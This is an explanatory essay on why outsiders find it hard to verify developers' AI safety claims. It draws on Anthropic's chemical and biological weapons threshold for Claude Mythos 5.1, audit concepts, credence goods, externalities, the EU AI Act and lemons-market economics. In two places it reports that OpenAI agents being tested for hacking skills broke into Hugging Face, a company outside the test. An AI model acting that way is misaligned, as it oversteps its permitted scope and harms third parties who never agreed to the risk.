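# Why it is hard for outsiders to verify that a general-purpose technology is safe

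## What it means to verify that a technology is safe

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a product, or the way the developer makes and runs it, keeps some harm below a stated level. Verifying the claim means checking whether it is true. People who fly, take medicines or ride in lifts depend on such claims but almost never check them personally; inspectors, laboratories and regulators do it for them. Safety checking is newer in artificial intelligence, and much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026).

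One such claim concerns Claude Mythos 5.1, a large language model (a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code) that the American AI company Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, states that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". Anthropic has since launched a successor (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, 2026), but it documented the earlier claim at length, and outsiders have tried to check it. What would an outsider need in order to believe it?

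An outsider would first have to know which harm Anthropic had in mind. The CB-2 threshold concerns new chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophe. Help with known weapons falls under a separate threshold, CB-1, and Anthropic treats the model as having crossed it as a precaution. A model crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing such new weapons now requires, so that a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

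The threshold defines the harm fairly precisely, but the level of risk less so. It describes a capability and gives no probability of an attack or number of casualties, so readers must decide for themselves whether a model that "cannot replace the specialist" also "adds little to the danger". The wording has also changed. The trigger once covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Anthropic now acknowledges that its models may give such actors significant help while staying below the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but the same model can pass under one wording and fail under the other, and an outsider who sees only the verdict will not know this.

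Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists rated the model about equal to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4. The results were less reassuring in another exercise, which gave five teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team combined PhD-level biology with skill in using language models. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, at least in this scenario. It based its conclusion on other weaknesses, including a shortage of new ideas,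 poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch, and reached that conclusion "with some uncertainty".

Outside reviewers examined this public evidence in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They thought the claim was likely true but were troubled by how little evidence supported it. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, three of them on the chemistry, and much of the grading was subjective. On one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, the reviewers estimated that the human comparison group had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. Three weeks later, Anthropic made the same claim in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, partly because the newer model had not improved on several of the failings the company had found in Mythos 5.1.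 A mistake about the earlier model could therefore carry over to the newer one.

The reviewers could go no further because they had only what Anthropic had published. Some of the unpublished evidence should stay private, because a full record of how a model helped to plan a biological attack would be useful to an attacker. The public will therefore never have all the evidence for a claim like this one, and has to rely on somebody who has seen more of it. Anthropic gave outside testers a version of the model to test for some other risks, but the reviewers found no disclosed third-party check of the chemical and biological claim.

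Fuller access can lead to a different verdict from the developer's. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, saw non-public material when it examined an Anthropic claim of February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. (This was a verdict on the argument. The risk may have been very low all the same.)

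Outsiders also need a reason to trust whoever examined the technology. In November 2026 OpenAI, a rival developer, named four outside research organisations, including METR, that would examine its systems from within. OpenAI promised them source code, training data, saved versions of models and conversations with its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). But OpenAI may withhold information from one of the four, Apollo Research, on grounds of security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo's assessors may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that assessors can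 ask to talk to other employees and that no standards for such arrangements yet exist. Anyone who reads a report from the assessors that finds no problems will have to ask what OpenAI let them see, though these restrictions don't make the assessors wrong or lenient.

### Verification, evaluation and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between verification, evaluation and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It ends in a stated degree of assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation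 meets a standard.

The biologists who scored Mythos 5.1 were evaluating it, and their work would have been an evaluation even if Anthropic had made no claims. The reviewers on LessWrong were attempting verification with little material to work from. An audit of the CB-2 claim would have gone much further. A qualified outsider would have read the records behind the scores, asked how Anthropic chose its experts, and checked who inside the company approved the conclusion and on what grounds.

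Even a careful evaluation does not verify a claim if it measures something other than what the claim is about. An auditor can verify some claims without testing a model, such as a claim that the developer switched on a safeguard it had promised. Audits also vary in how much the auditor relies on what the company tells it, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to distinguish them.

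None of these activities yields proof. In computer science, "formal verification" means mathematically proving that a technical claim holds under stated assumptions, but nobody knows how to write such a proof for "cannot replace a world-leading specialist". An earlier report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), uses a looser definition, under which a claim is verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and arguments can bear on how likely it is to be true. The CB-2 claim meets this definition, though "functionally substitute" is vague enough that people could disagree about what would falsify it, while "We develop AI responsibly" does not meet it as it stands. The same report acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

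### Who the outsiders are

An outsider here is anyone who needs to know whether the product is safe but does not work for the developer. Outsiders have different decisions to make, so evidence that is good enough for one may be useless to another.

A buyer, such as a hospital choosing a language model, must decide whether to use it, for which tasks, and with how much supervision. Trying the model on the hospital's own documents helps, but the hospital also runs a legal risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that the standard of care for using such systems is unsettled. A court may therefore later find a decision negligent even if it looked reasonable when the hospital made it.

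An insurer has to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be before it can set a price. A developer's statement that it considers the risk low provides neither estimate. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related harms from their policies.

A regulator decides whether to permit a product, restrict it or order it off the market, and after an accident it has to work out what happened. The 2020 report describes the regulator's difficulty through two questions about self-driving cars: can the regulator trace the steps that led to a crash, and what standard should it compare the company's safety claims against? The second question is easy to overlook, but without a standard, even a regulator with complete records has nothing to compare them with.

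An auditor is an outsider that the developer gives inside access. It decides whether the evidence is strong enough for it to sign a conclusion that the others will rely on.

Bystanders, who neither make nor use the product, have the least leverage. They have no purchase to refuse and no contract under which to request documents. They can only object, vote, move away from the hazard where possible, or sue afterwards. In the case of the CB-2 claim, nearly everyone on earth is a bystander.

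Rival developers are outsiders too. A company that would like to spend more on safety may want to know whether its competitors are following good practice, but it usually cannot find out.

### Why using a product does not settle the matter

Buyers learn a great deal about most products without an auditor, but they often don't learn about safety this way. A classification from economics helps to show why. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying (a coat), from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns through use (a restaurant meal). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) recounts that Darby and Karni's typical example was repair work.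 A car may run well after a garage fits a new part, but the owner still does not know whether the old one needed replacing.

These labels fit particular qualities better than they fit whole products. An office can find out in an afternoon how well a language model drafts letters, but a user can learn little about the risk of rare harm from their own experience. Suppose that one product seriously injures 1 user in 10,000 each year and a competing product injures 1 in 1,000,000. Over ten years, a user has about a 99.9% chance of escaping injury with the first product (0.9999 to the tenth power) and about a 99.999% chance with the second. A user who goes ten years without injury has therefore learned almost nothing about which product they have, even though one is a hundred times as dangerous as the other.

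Someone who could pool the records of a million users would see the difference within a year, because one group would have about 100 injuries and the other about 1. This is how regulators and insurers can detect some credence qualities that individual buyers can't. But pooling works only after injuries have happened, and only if people report them and trace them to the right product. It doesn't help with a harm like the one behind CB-2, where a single event would be a catastrophe.

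Sellers can take advantage of buyers' ignorance. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models competing suppliers whose customers cannot assess the service they need either before or after buying it. The model has no equilibrium without fraud, so honest dealing by every supplier is not a stable outcome. These customers are more like a car owner at a garage than a company licensing an AI model, so the result is a reason for caution about AI sellers but doesn't show how much they deceive buyers.

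People can trust a credence good even though they cannot judge its quality themselves. Air passengers cannot judge an aircraft before the flight, and they learn very little from a safe landing about the risk they ran, yet they still fly. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020 that passengers' trust comes from the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around air safety rather than from manufacturers' publicity. They added that recent crashes had shown that even these safeguards are imperfect.

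### External harm, and technologies with many uses

Aircraft passengers choose to board, but a technology can also harm people who neither made nor bought it. Economists call such harm external, or a negative externality, when the price does not reflect it. If a program wipes its owner's files, the harm is not external, because the loss falls on the buyer, who can complain, demand a refund or go elsewhere. If a factory's soot dirties its neighbours' washing, the harm is external when the factory pays nothing. If it has to compensate them in full, they still suffer the soot, but the cost enters the price of the goods.

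In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had not built the agents and was not a customer for their work. Buyers have good reason to press a developer about harms they would suffer themselves, but much less reason to spend money checking for harms to third parties such as Hugging Face.

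How many people a technology could harm depends partly on how widely it spreads. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (working paper 1992, journal version 1995), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg used the term "general-purpose technology" for one that spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electricity is a standard example, and the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists it alongside steam engines, semiconductors and the internet. Electricity reached factories, homes, hospitals and railways, became cheaper to generate over decades, and made possible inventions such as radio and the X-ray machine.

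A narrow product, such as a car's braking system or a hospital alarm that warns of sepsis, is built for a single defined task. Someone testing a brake can write down beforehand what it is for and, roughly, the conditions it will meet. Nobody could have done that for electricity in 1890 or can do it now for a language model whose customers include schoolchildren, banks and armies. Such a model is called "general-purpose AI" because it can perform a wide variety of tasks. Whether AI as a whole is a general-purpose technology in the economists' sense is a separate question about its effect on the economy. Brundage and colleagues observe that cars, aircraft and food supply chains, which have more definite uses, often receive stricter independent scrutiny than the most advanced AI does. In many cases that scrutiny began only after a disaster.

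### Three obstacles

Three obstacles make it hard for an outsider to justify believing a developer's claim that a technology is safe. The first is information asymmetry, meaning that the developer knows things that bear on safety and the outsider does not. Second, the developer, or a tester who depends on it, may gain from cutting corners, which means spending less on safety, or on finding out about safety, than the developer would if it bore all the resulting harm. Third, a product may be so complex, with so many uses and possible behaviours, that nobody can test it fully.

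Information asymmetry means that a company has facts outsiders can't see. Anthropic, for example, holds records of its experts' sessions with Mythos 5.1, and an auditor allowed to read them would know more within a week. Even full access to the company's files would not solve the problem of complexity, because nobody yet knows what a determined and well-funded team could achieve with the model over two years. The incentive to cut corners makes both problems worse, since a company can hide a bad result or decline to run the test that might have produced one.

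A developer that reports "no evidence" of a danger may have searched thoroughly, searched only a little, or found something it preferred to describe in other words. It is hard for outsiders to tell which, because the published sentence can be the same in all three cases. A right to inspect the developer's records would expose the third case and probably the second. But if the search was thorough and the test could not detect the danger, inspectors will find nothing wrong.

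## Why AI is treated as a general-purpose technology with external harms

The case for treating AI differently from a car's brakes or a sepsis alarm is that the same AI model is used in many kinds of work, and that some of its harm falls on people who neither make nor buy it. Economists can test the first claim against Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three criteria for a general-purpose technology: spread across sectors, continual improvement, and inventions in the sectors that use the technology.

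In their review *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) is a general-purpose technology. An OECD review, *Is Generative AI a General Purpose Technology*, finds that it has "considerable potential to qualify" as one.

### The three criteria

Estimates of AI's spread vary a great deal. The U.S. Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% said yes between December 2025 and May 2026. By early October the share was 24.6%, and 27.6% in health care, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. ENS-PSL (2026) reports that the share of firms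 using AI in Europe rose from 8.7% to 20% in two years, and that 52% of large firms and 17% of small ones use it.

AI has also spread unevenly across sectors. In the United States, information, professional services, education and finance lead in adoption, while agriculture, transport and construction lag, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

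Other surveys give much higher figures, partly because they reach more large companies, but they also suggest that most use is shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI, but that the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

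The evidence for continual improvement is stronger. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), puts the doubling time for this task length at several months, though METR's tasks come mainly from software and machine learning. Computing costs have fallen too. Baily and colleagues compare a $349 graphics chip from 2007 with a $299 one from 2024, and their figures imply that a dollar bought about 59 times as much computation in 2024 as in 2007.

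The evidence that AI leads to inventions in the sectors that use it is mixed. The criterion is whether hospitals, banks and factories use the technology to invent things of their own. Baily and colleagues point to chat interfaces, coding assistants, software that connects models to robots, and agents that handle medical paperwork. Some of these are weak evidence because AI companies made them. ChatGPT, for instance, came from OpenAI, which also built the underlying model. Patents provide some evidence of invention in other sectors. The OECD counted 32,780 generative-AI patent applications in software between 2000 and 2023, 5,994 in life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance, according to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*. But a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention. As evidence against the criterion being met, Baily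 and colleagues cite Bresnahan's observation that firms had mostly adopted AI where they needed to reorganise least.

The main evidence that AI is not a general-purpose technology is its small effect on output so far. In experiments, AI tools consistently make people faster at particular tasks, but Soto and colleagues find that productivity trends in the sectors most exposed to AI have not diverged from those elsewhere. Writing code 10% faster does not make a firm 10% more productive if the code then waits a week for review.

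Earlier general-purpose technologies were slow to raise output too. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that electricity's gains took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it. The comparison is fair, but it makes the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology hard to test. If weak output figures are expected for the first few decades, they aren't evidence for or against that claim.

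A model can cause harm in a sector as soon as people there start to use it, whereas a productivity boom requires firms to reorganise. The safety argument therefore holds whether or not the boom comes. It depends on how many different uses a model has, and models already have a great many, even if most firms use them lightly.

### Who gets hurt, and how

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a car recall to illustrate external harm. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who had chosen the car. The paper sorts the risks of AI into misuse, accidents and "structural risks", meaning harm that comes from how a technology changes society.

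In misuse, a customer uses the product to harm someone else. In January 2024 a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Neither the voters nor Biden had any dealings with the company whose software cloned the voice. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) discusses such robocalls, as well as fabricated intimate images of real people, which it describes as a current and well-documented harm.

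AI accidents can harm bystanders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company outside the test. Individuals have also sued over damaging falsehoods that chatbots allegedly invented about them, which can happen to people who have never used a chatbot.

Some harms are spread so thinly across society that nobody can point to a single victim or moment. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes entrenched discrimination, worse working conditions, concentrated power and polluted information. Effects on employment are the easiest to measure. Baily and colleagues cite research showing that growth in demand for programmers slowed noticeably after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. But interest rates had also risen that year and technology firms were cutting back after a hiring boom, so the timing alone is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused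 the slowdown. Many economists would also hesitate to call a lost job an external harm in the strict sense, because the loss comes about through wages and prices, and customers may gain what the worker loses. Polluted information fits the definition better, since it can mislead people who have never paid for an AI product, but it is harder to measure.

### Many products, few models

A fault in one model can also spread to every product built on it. Wang and colleagues report that training a large general-purpose model takes roughly 100 times as much computation as training earlier systems, so only a few companies supply the most capable ones. A hospital's note-taking software, a bank's chat assistant and a school's tutoring program may all run on the same model without their users knowing.

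Suppose 100 hospitals each run a separate system, and each system has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. On average one hospital a year has a fault, and in about 63% of years at least one does. Now suppose all 100 hospitals use the same model, which also has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. The average is still one hospital a year, but either no hospital has the fault or all 100 do. Someone who watched the shared model for ten years would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and could easily conclude that it was the safer arrangement.

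So many computers ran Microsoft Windows in the 2000s that a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) could exploit the same weakness in all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor use this precedent to argue against policies that would leave only a few companies with powerful models. But when many products share a model, one repair can fix them all, and an inspector has one model to examine instead of 100.

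### Why nobody checks the whole

These facts about use and harm support an argument about who will do the checking:

1. One model serves many uses in many sectors.
2. Some of the harm falls on people outside the sale, often in a different sector from the buyer.
3. A buyer has little reason to pay for checks that protect strangers, and it sees only its own use of the model.
4. A sector regulator has a duty to the public, but only within its sector. A medical regulator may question how a hospital uses a model, but has no say over a bank that uses the same one.
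5. So no single buyer or sector regulator has both the reason and the means to check everything the model does.

The developer is better placed than any of them to do it, but external harm weakens its incentive to spend on safety.

The argument's weakest step is about regulators. Each has limited powers, but together they may oversee most uses. If a competent regulator oversaw every use, it would hardly matter that none of them checked the technology as a whole. The argument therefore also has to assume that some serious harms fall outside every regulator's sector.

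The premise that AI's harms escape existing regulators is doubtful for unfair lending, which bank supervisors already deal with. It is much more plausible for misuse, since a fraudster does not apply to any regulator for approval. Faults in a shared model could also escape every regulator, because each may examine the product in front of it and assume that another has examined the model inside.

### The objection that AI is a normal technology

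In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is a general-purpose technology. They call it "normal" because they expect its effects, like those of electricity and the internet, to arrive over decades and institutions to be able to adapt. They note that in August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators demand evidence first. On this view, society will have time to find many of AI's faults one use at a time.

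"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. A persuasive email may be an advertisement or part of a fraud, depending on what the sender does with it, and the model that writes it lacks that information. If the harm depends on such context, no outsider could confirm, by testing the model alone, that people cannot misuse it.

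The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what Kapoor and Narayanan say about jobs and growth but not their view of safety. He argues that AI is abnormal because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers did not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up. They think restrictions on powerful models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best closed ones.

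Whether defenders can keep up is uncertain. The same essay acknowledges that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the American government has a weak record of preparing for such problems. A review in Jotwell adds that the argument does not apply to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes.

The two sides disagree more about restrictions than about outside checks. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both sides support, and object mainly to governments deciding in advance who may build or release a model.

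A related objection, that AI's external harms are nothing unusual, is largely right about the kinds of harm. Cars kill pedestrians, and the internet spread bomb-making instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that the American government once restricted encryption software because criminals could use it. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But the case for outside checks does not require AI to be unique. The danger cars pose to pedestrians, for example, is a good reason to inspect brakes.

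Electricity is a harder comparison because it has many uses and can kill bystanders, yet nobody certifies it as a whole. Inspectors check wiring, appliances and power stations separately, and this works well. Someone testing a kettle doesn't need to know where the power comes from, because the current from one power station behaves much like the current from another. But language models differ from one another and from one version to the next, and a product built on a model can inherit its faults. Whether separate checks would also be enough for AI depends on how many of those faults a test of the finished product would catch.

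### Should rules follow the model or the use?

Wang and colleagues would generally regulate how AI is used. A hiring tool raises questions about discrimination, a legal drafting tool about confidentiality, and a children's story generator about suitable content. All three may run on the same model, and such uses often share only technical properties, such as the model's size and the amount of computation used to train it.

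Rules based on those properties can miss the danger. A computation threshold may exclude a small system that spreads misinformation and include a harmless one that models the climate. Such rules also encourage evasion. When the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting crops may be at least as risky.

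They make an exception, allowing a regulator to target the technology itself, when rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They suggest that AI that could help someone engineer a pandemic may justify such a rule. Even then, they would have regulators consider every step between an idea and an attack, because an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory.

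A practical weakness of rules on use is that they place responsibility on the company that deploys a model, which may know little about how the developer built it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company can also adapt a model so thoroughly that a court struggles to separate its work from the developer's. American product liability law usually holds the supplier of a component responsible only if the component was defective or the supplier played a substantial part in fitting it into the product. That rule works less well for a model that another firm has retrained on its own data than for a bolt, which stays the same when fitted to a machine. For these reasons Wang and colleagues would not excuse the original developers, who keep access to the core of the system and have great market power.

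Many proposals combine the two approaches. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five from the United States. One, from the AI Now Institute and two other campaigning groups, would ban some uses and require developers to give outside auditors full access to their data and to the interfaces through which other software uses their models.

### How the EU defines the models it regulates

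The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also combines them. It sets rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues quote its definition, under which a general-purpose model "displays significant generality," can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however the provider sells it, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition mentions models that learn from large amounts of data by self-supervision (for a language model, learning to fill in missing words), but does not require this method.

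The EU AI Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the most powerful models that significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could damage public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products companies build on the model. A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

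The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A provider can argue that its model should not count despite passing the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can demand information from the providers.

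This approach assumes that some dangers come from the model itself, so people can test for them before knowing how customers will use it. The assumption is reasonable when the danger is that the model could help someone make weapons, or that it has a fault which every product built on it inherits. It is less convincing for unfair lending, which depends heavily on how a bank uses the model's answers.

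The threshold also uses computation as a proxy for danger, which becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. Baily and colleagues report that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability kept falling at that pace, a model that took 10^25 operations in August 2024, when the Act came into force, would take about a tenth as many in November 2026. A developer could then build an equally capable model well below the threshold, and the Commission would have to notice and designate it.

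## What developers know and outsiders do not

The European Commission can designate a model below the Act's threshold only if it learns enough about the model to suspect a danger. The developer has that knowledge first and may be the only one who has it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof's paper on used cars, showed how this kind of information asymmetry can harm a market.

### How hidden quality drives out safe products

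Suppose suppliers sell two kinds of product that look identical. A safe one is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 20. Both are worth more than they cost, so if buyers could tell them apart, safe ones would sell for up to 100 and unsafe ones for up to 40.

Now suppose buyers can't tell safe products from unsafe ones and know only that a share q of all products is safe. The average product is worth 100q + 40(1 − q), or 40 + 60q, and competition among buyers pushes the price up to that amount. A safe supplier covers its costs of 70 only if 40 + 60q is at least 70, so at least half of the products must be safe.

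If 40 suppliers out of 100 are safe, buyers who cannot tell them apart offer 64. The safe suppliers would lose 6 on every sale, so they leave. Buyers realise that only unsafe products remain, and the price drops to 40. With full information, the 100 sales would have created gains of 2,400 (30 on each of the 40 safe products and 20 on each of the 60 unsafe ones). Even though nobody has lied, the gains are now only 1,200.

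If 60 out of 100 suppliers are safe, the price is 76 and all 100 stay in the market. An unsafe supplier then earns 56 on each sale and a safe one earns 6. If buyers knew which suppliers were safe, an unsafe supplier would earn 20 and a safe one 30. Hidden quality can therefore make it more profitable to be unsafe, even in a market that seems to work.

People trade used cars because sellers have found ways to reassure buyers, such as warranties, brands and inspections. Akerlof's result applies where these are missing or weak. The most capable AI models come from a few well-known companies that want their customers to return, so reputation gives buyers some reassurance. It gives less reassurance about rare harms, because few customers ever see them.

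### What a certificate is worth

A safe supplier can charge 100 if it has a certificate that buyers trust. If fewer than half the products are safe, the supplier would leave the market without the certificate, so the certificate is worth the supplier's entire profit of 30 a sale. If more than half are safe, the certificate raises the price from 40 + 60q to 100, where q is the share of products that are safe. That is a gain of 60(1 − q), or 24 when 60% of products are safe and 6 when 90% are.

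These figures assume that no other supplier has a certificate. Once the other safe suppliers have them, buyers assume any uncertified product is unsafe and pay 40 for it, and the certificate is worth 30 again. Suppose 90% of products are safe and a certificate costs 25 a sale. If nobody buys one, each safe supplier earns 24 and has no reason to spend 25 to raise its price by 6. If all the others buy one, a safe supplier earns 5 if it does too and nothing if it doesn't. Either situation can last, so a market may go without certificates for years even though every safe supplier would buy one if the others did.

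Better information for buyers solves the lemons problem, but it doesn't protect bystanders unless buyers care about strangers or have to compensate them. Suppose each unsafe product also does bystanders 50 worth of harm. The product costs 20 to supply, and a fully informed buyer will still pay up to 40 for it, so buyer and seller share a gain of 20. Counting the harm to bystanders, the sale makes society 30 worse off.

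### Why firms might disclose without being told to

Suppliers of safe products can address the problem Akerlof described by showing buyers their test results. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that this could lead nearly every firm to disclose, including firms with poor results.

Suppose ten firms have safety scores from 1 to 10, one firm at each score, and each can prove its score at no cost. If none of them publishes, buyers assume that every firm has the average score, 5.5, so the firm with a 10 gains by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent firms average 5, so the firm with a 9 publishes too, and so on until only the firm with a 1 is left, with nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. It leads buyers to treat silence as a sign of the worst score, without any government requiring disclosure.

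Even a modest cost of publishing stops the process early. Suppose publishing costs a firm the equivalent of 2 points. The firm with a 6 still publishes, because it nets 4, and if it stayed silent buyers would assume it was a 3.5, the average of all six firms. The firm with a 5 would net 3, which is no better than the average of the remaining five, so it gains nothing by publishing. The weakest five stay silent, and buyers cannot tell the 1 from the 5.

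Unravelling also requires that buyers can check what a firm publishes, notice what it leaves out, and know that it has a result to leave out. Outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that never ran a test from one that ran it and withheld a bad result. A developer that publishes only the best five of its twenty test scores tells the truth but reveals little. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that sellers in many markets disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, and make important features hard to understand. Makers of healthier foods volunteered nutrition labels, while makers of less healthy foods often did not, and compulsory labels then changed what people bought. But compulsory disclosure also has side effects. Public report cards on health care changed which providers patients chose, and also led some providers to select patients who would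 improve their figures.

Unravelling may never begin when the harm falls on bystanders. If buyers won't pay more for a product that is safer for bystanders, the firm with a 10 gains no sales by publishing its score, and the others lose none by staying silent. Some developers publish such evidence without buyers forcing them to, as Anthropic did for its claim about biological and chemical weapons, perhaps to satisfy governments, employees or the wider public.

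### An experiment with AI lemons

Erlei and colleagues also tested how people behave in a market for lemons made up of AI systems. They recruited 330 people online, gave each of them 30 decisions, and paid a small sum for every correct answer. The decisions included whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

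Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. Every good system scored well, but so did a third of the lemons, which had learned from poor data and failed outside the test. A last group of 30 people, facing nine lemons, also saw the quality of the data and could identify the one good system with certainty.

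People who saw only names delegated too rarely when lemons were scarce and too often when they were common, and they learned little over 30 rounds. Seeing the accuracy score did not change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose much better systems. With three lemons in the pool, participants who saw the score got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten than those who did not. With six lemons, they got about 0.8 more. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

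Arithmetic explains part of that decline. With three lemons, a high-scoring system has a 7 in 8 chance of being good. The chance falls to 2 in 3 with six lemons and to 1 in 4 with nine, at which point a participant would do better to ignore the machines. A label that some bad products can earn becomes less informative as bad products become more common, so partial disclosure helped participants least in the market where they most needed help.

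Full disclosure helped far more, adding about three correct answers in ten. Yet participants who could identify a system that was right nine times in ten still made 42% of the decisions themselves, which cost them nearly a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this.

The experiment tests only the buyers' side of Akerlof's argument. The researchers fixed the price and simulated the sellers, so good suppliers could not leave and bad ones could not change what they disclosed. Participants also learned immediately whether each answer was right, which is rarely possible with safety, and their mistakes harmed nobody else. The experiment is fairly good evidence that simple, truthful labels help people choose, but it did not test whether developers would supply them.

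### What AI developers keep to themselves

Developers know more than outsiders about the text and images their models were trained on. An outsider needs this information to judge whether a model worked out the answer to a test question or reproduced it from its training data. Developers also hold unpublished test results and the full records behind published ones, such as the records of Anthropic's sessions with biologists.

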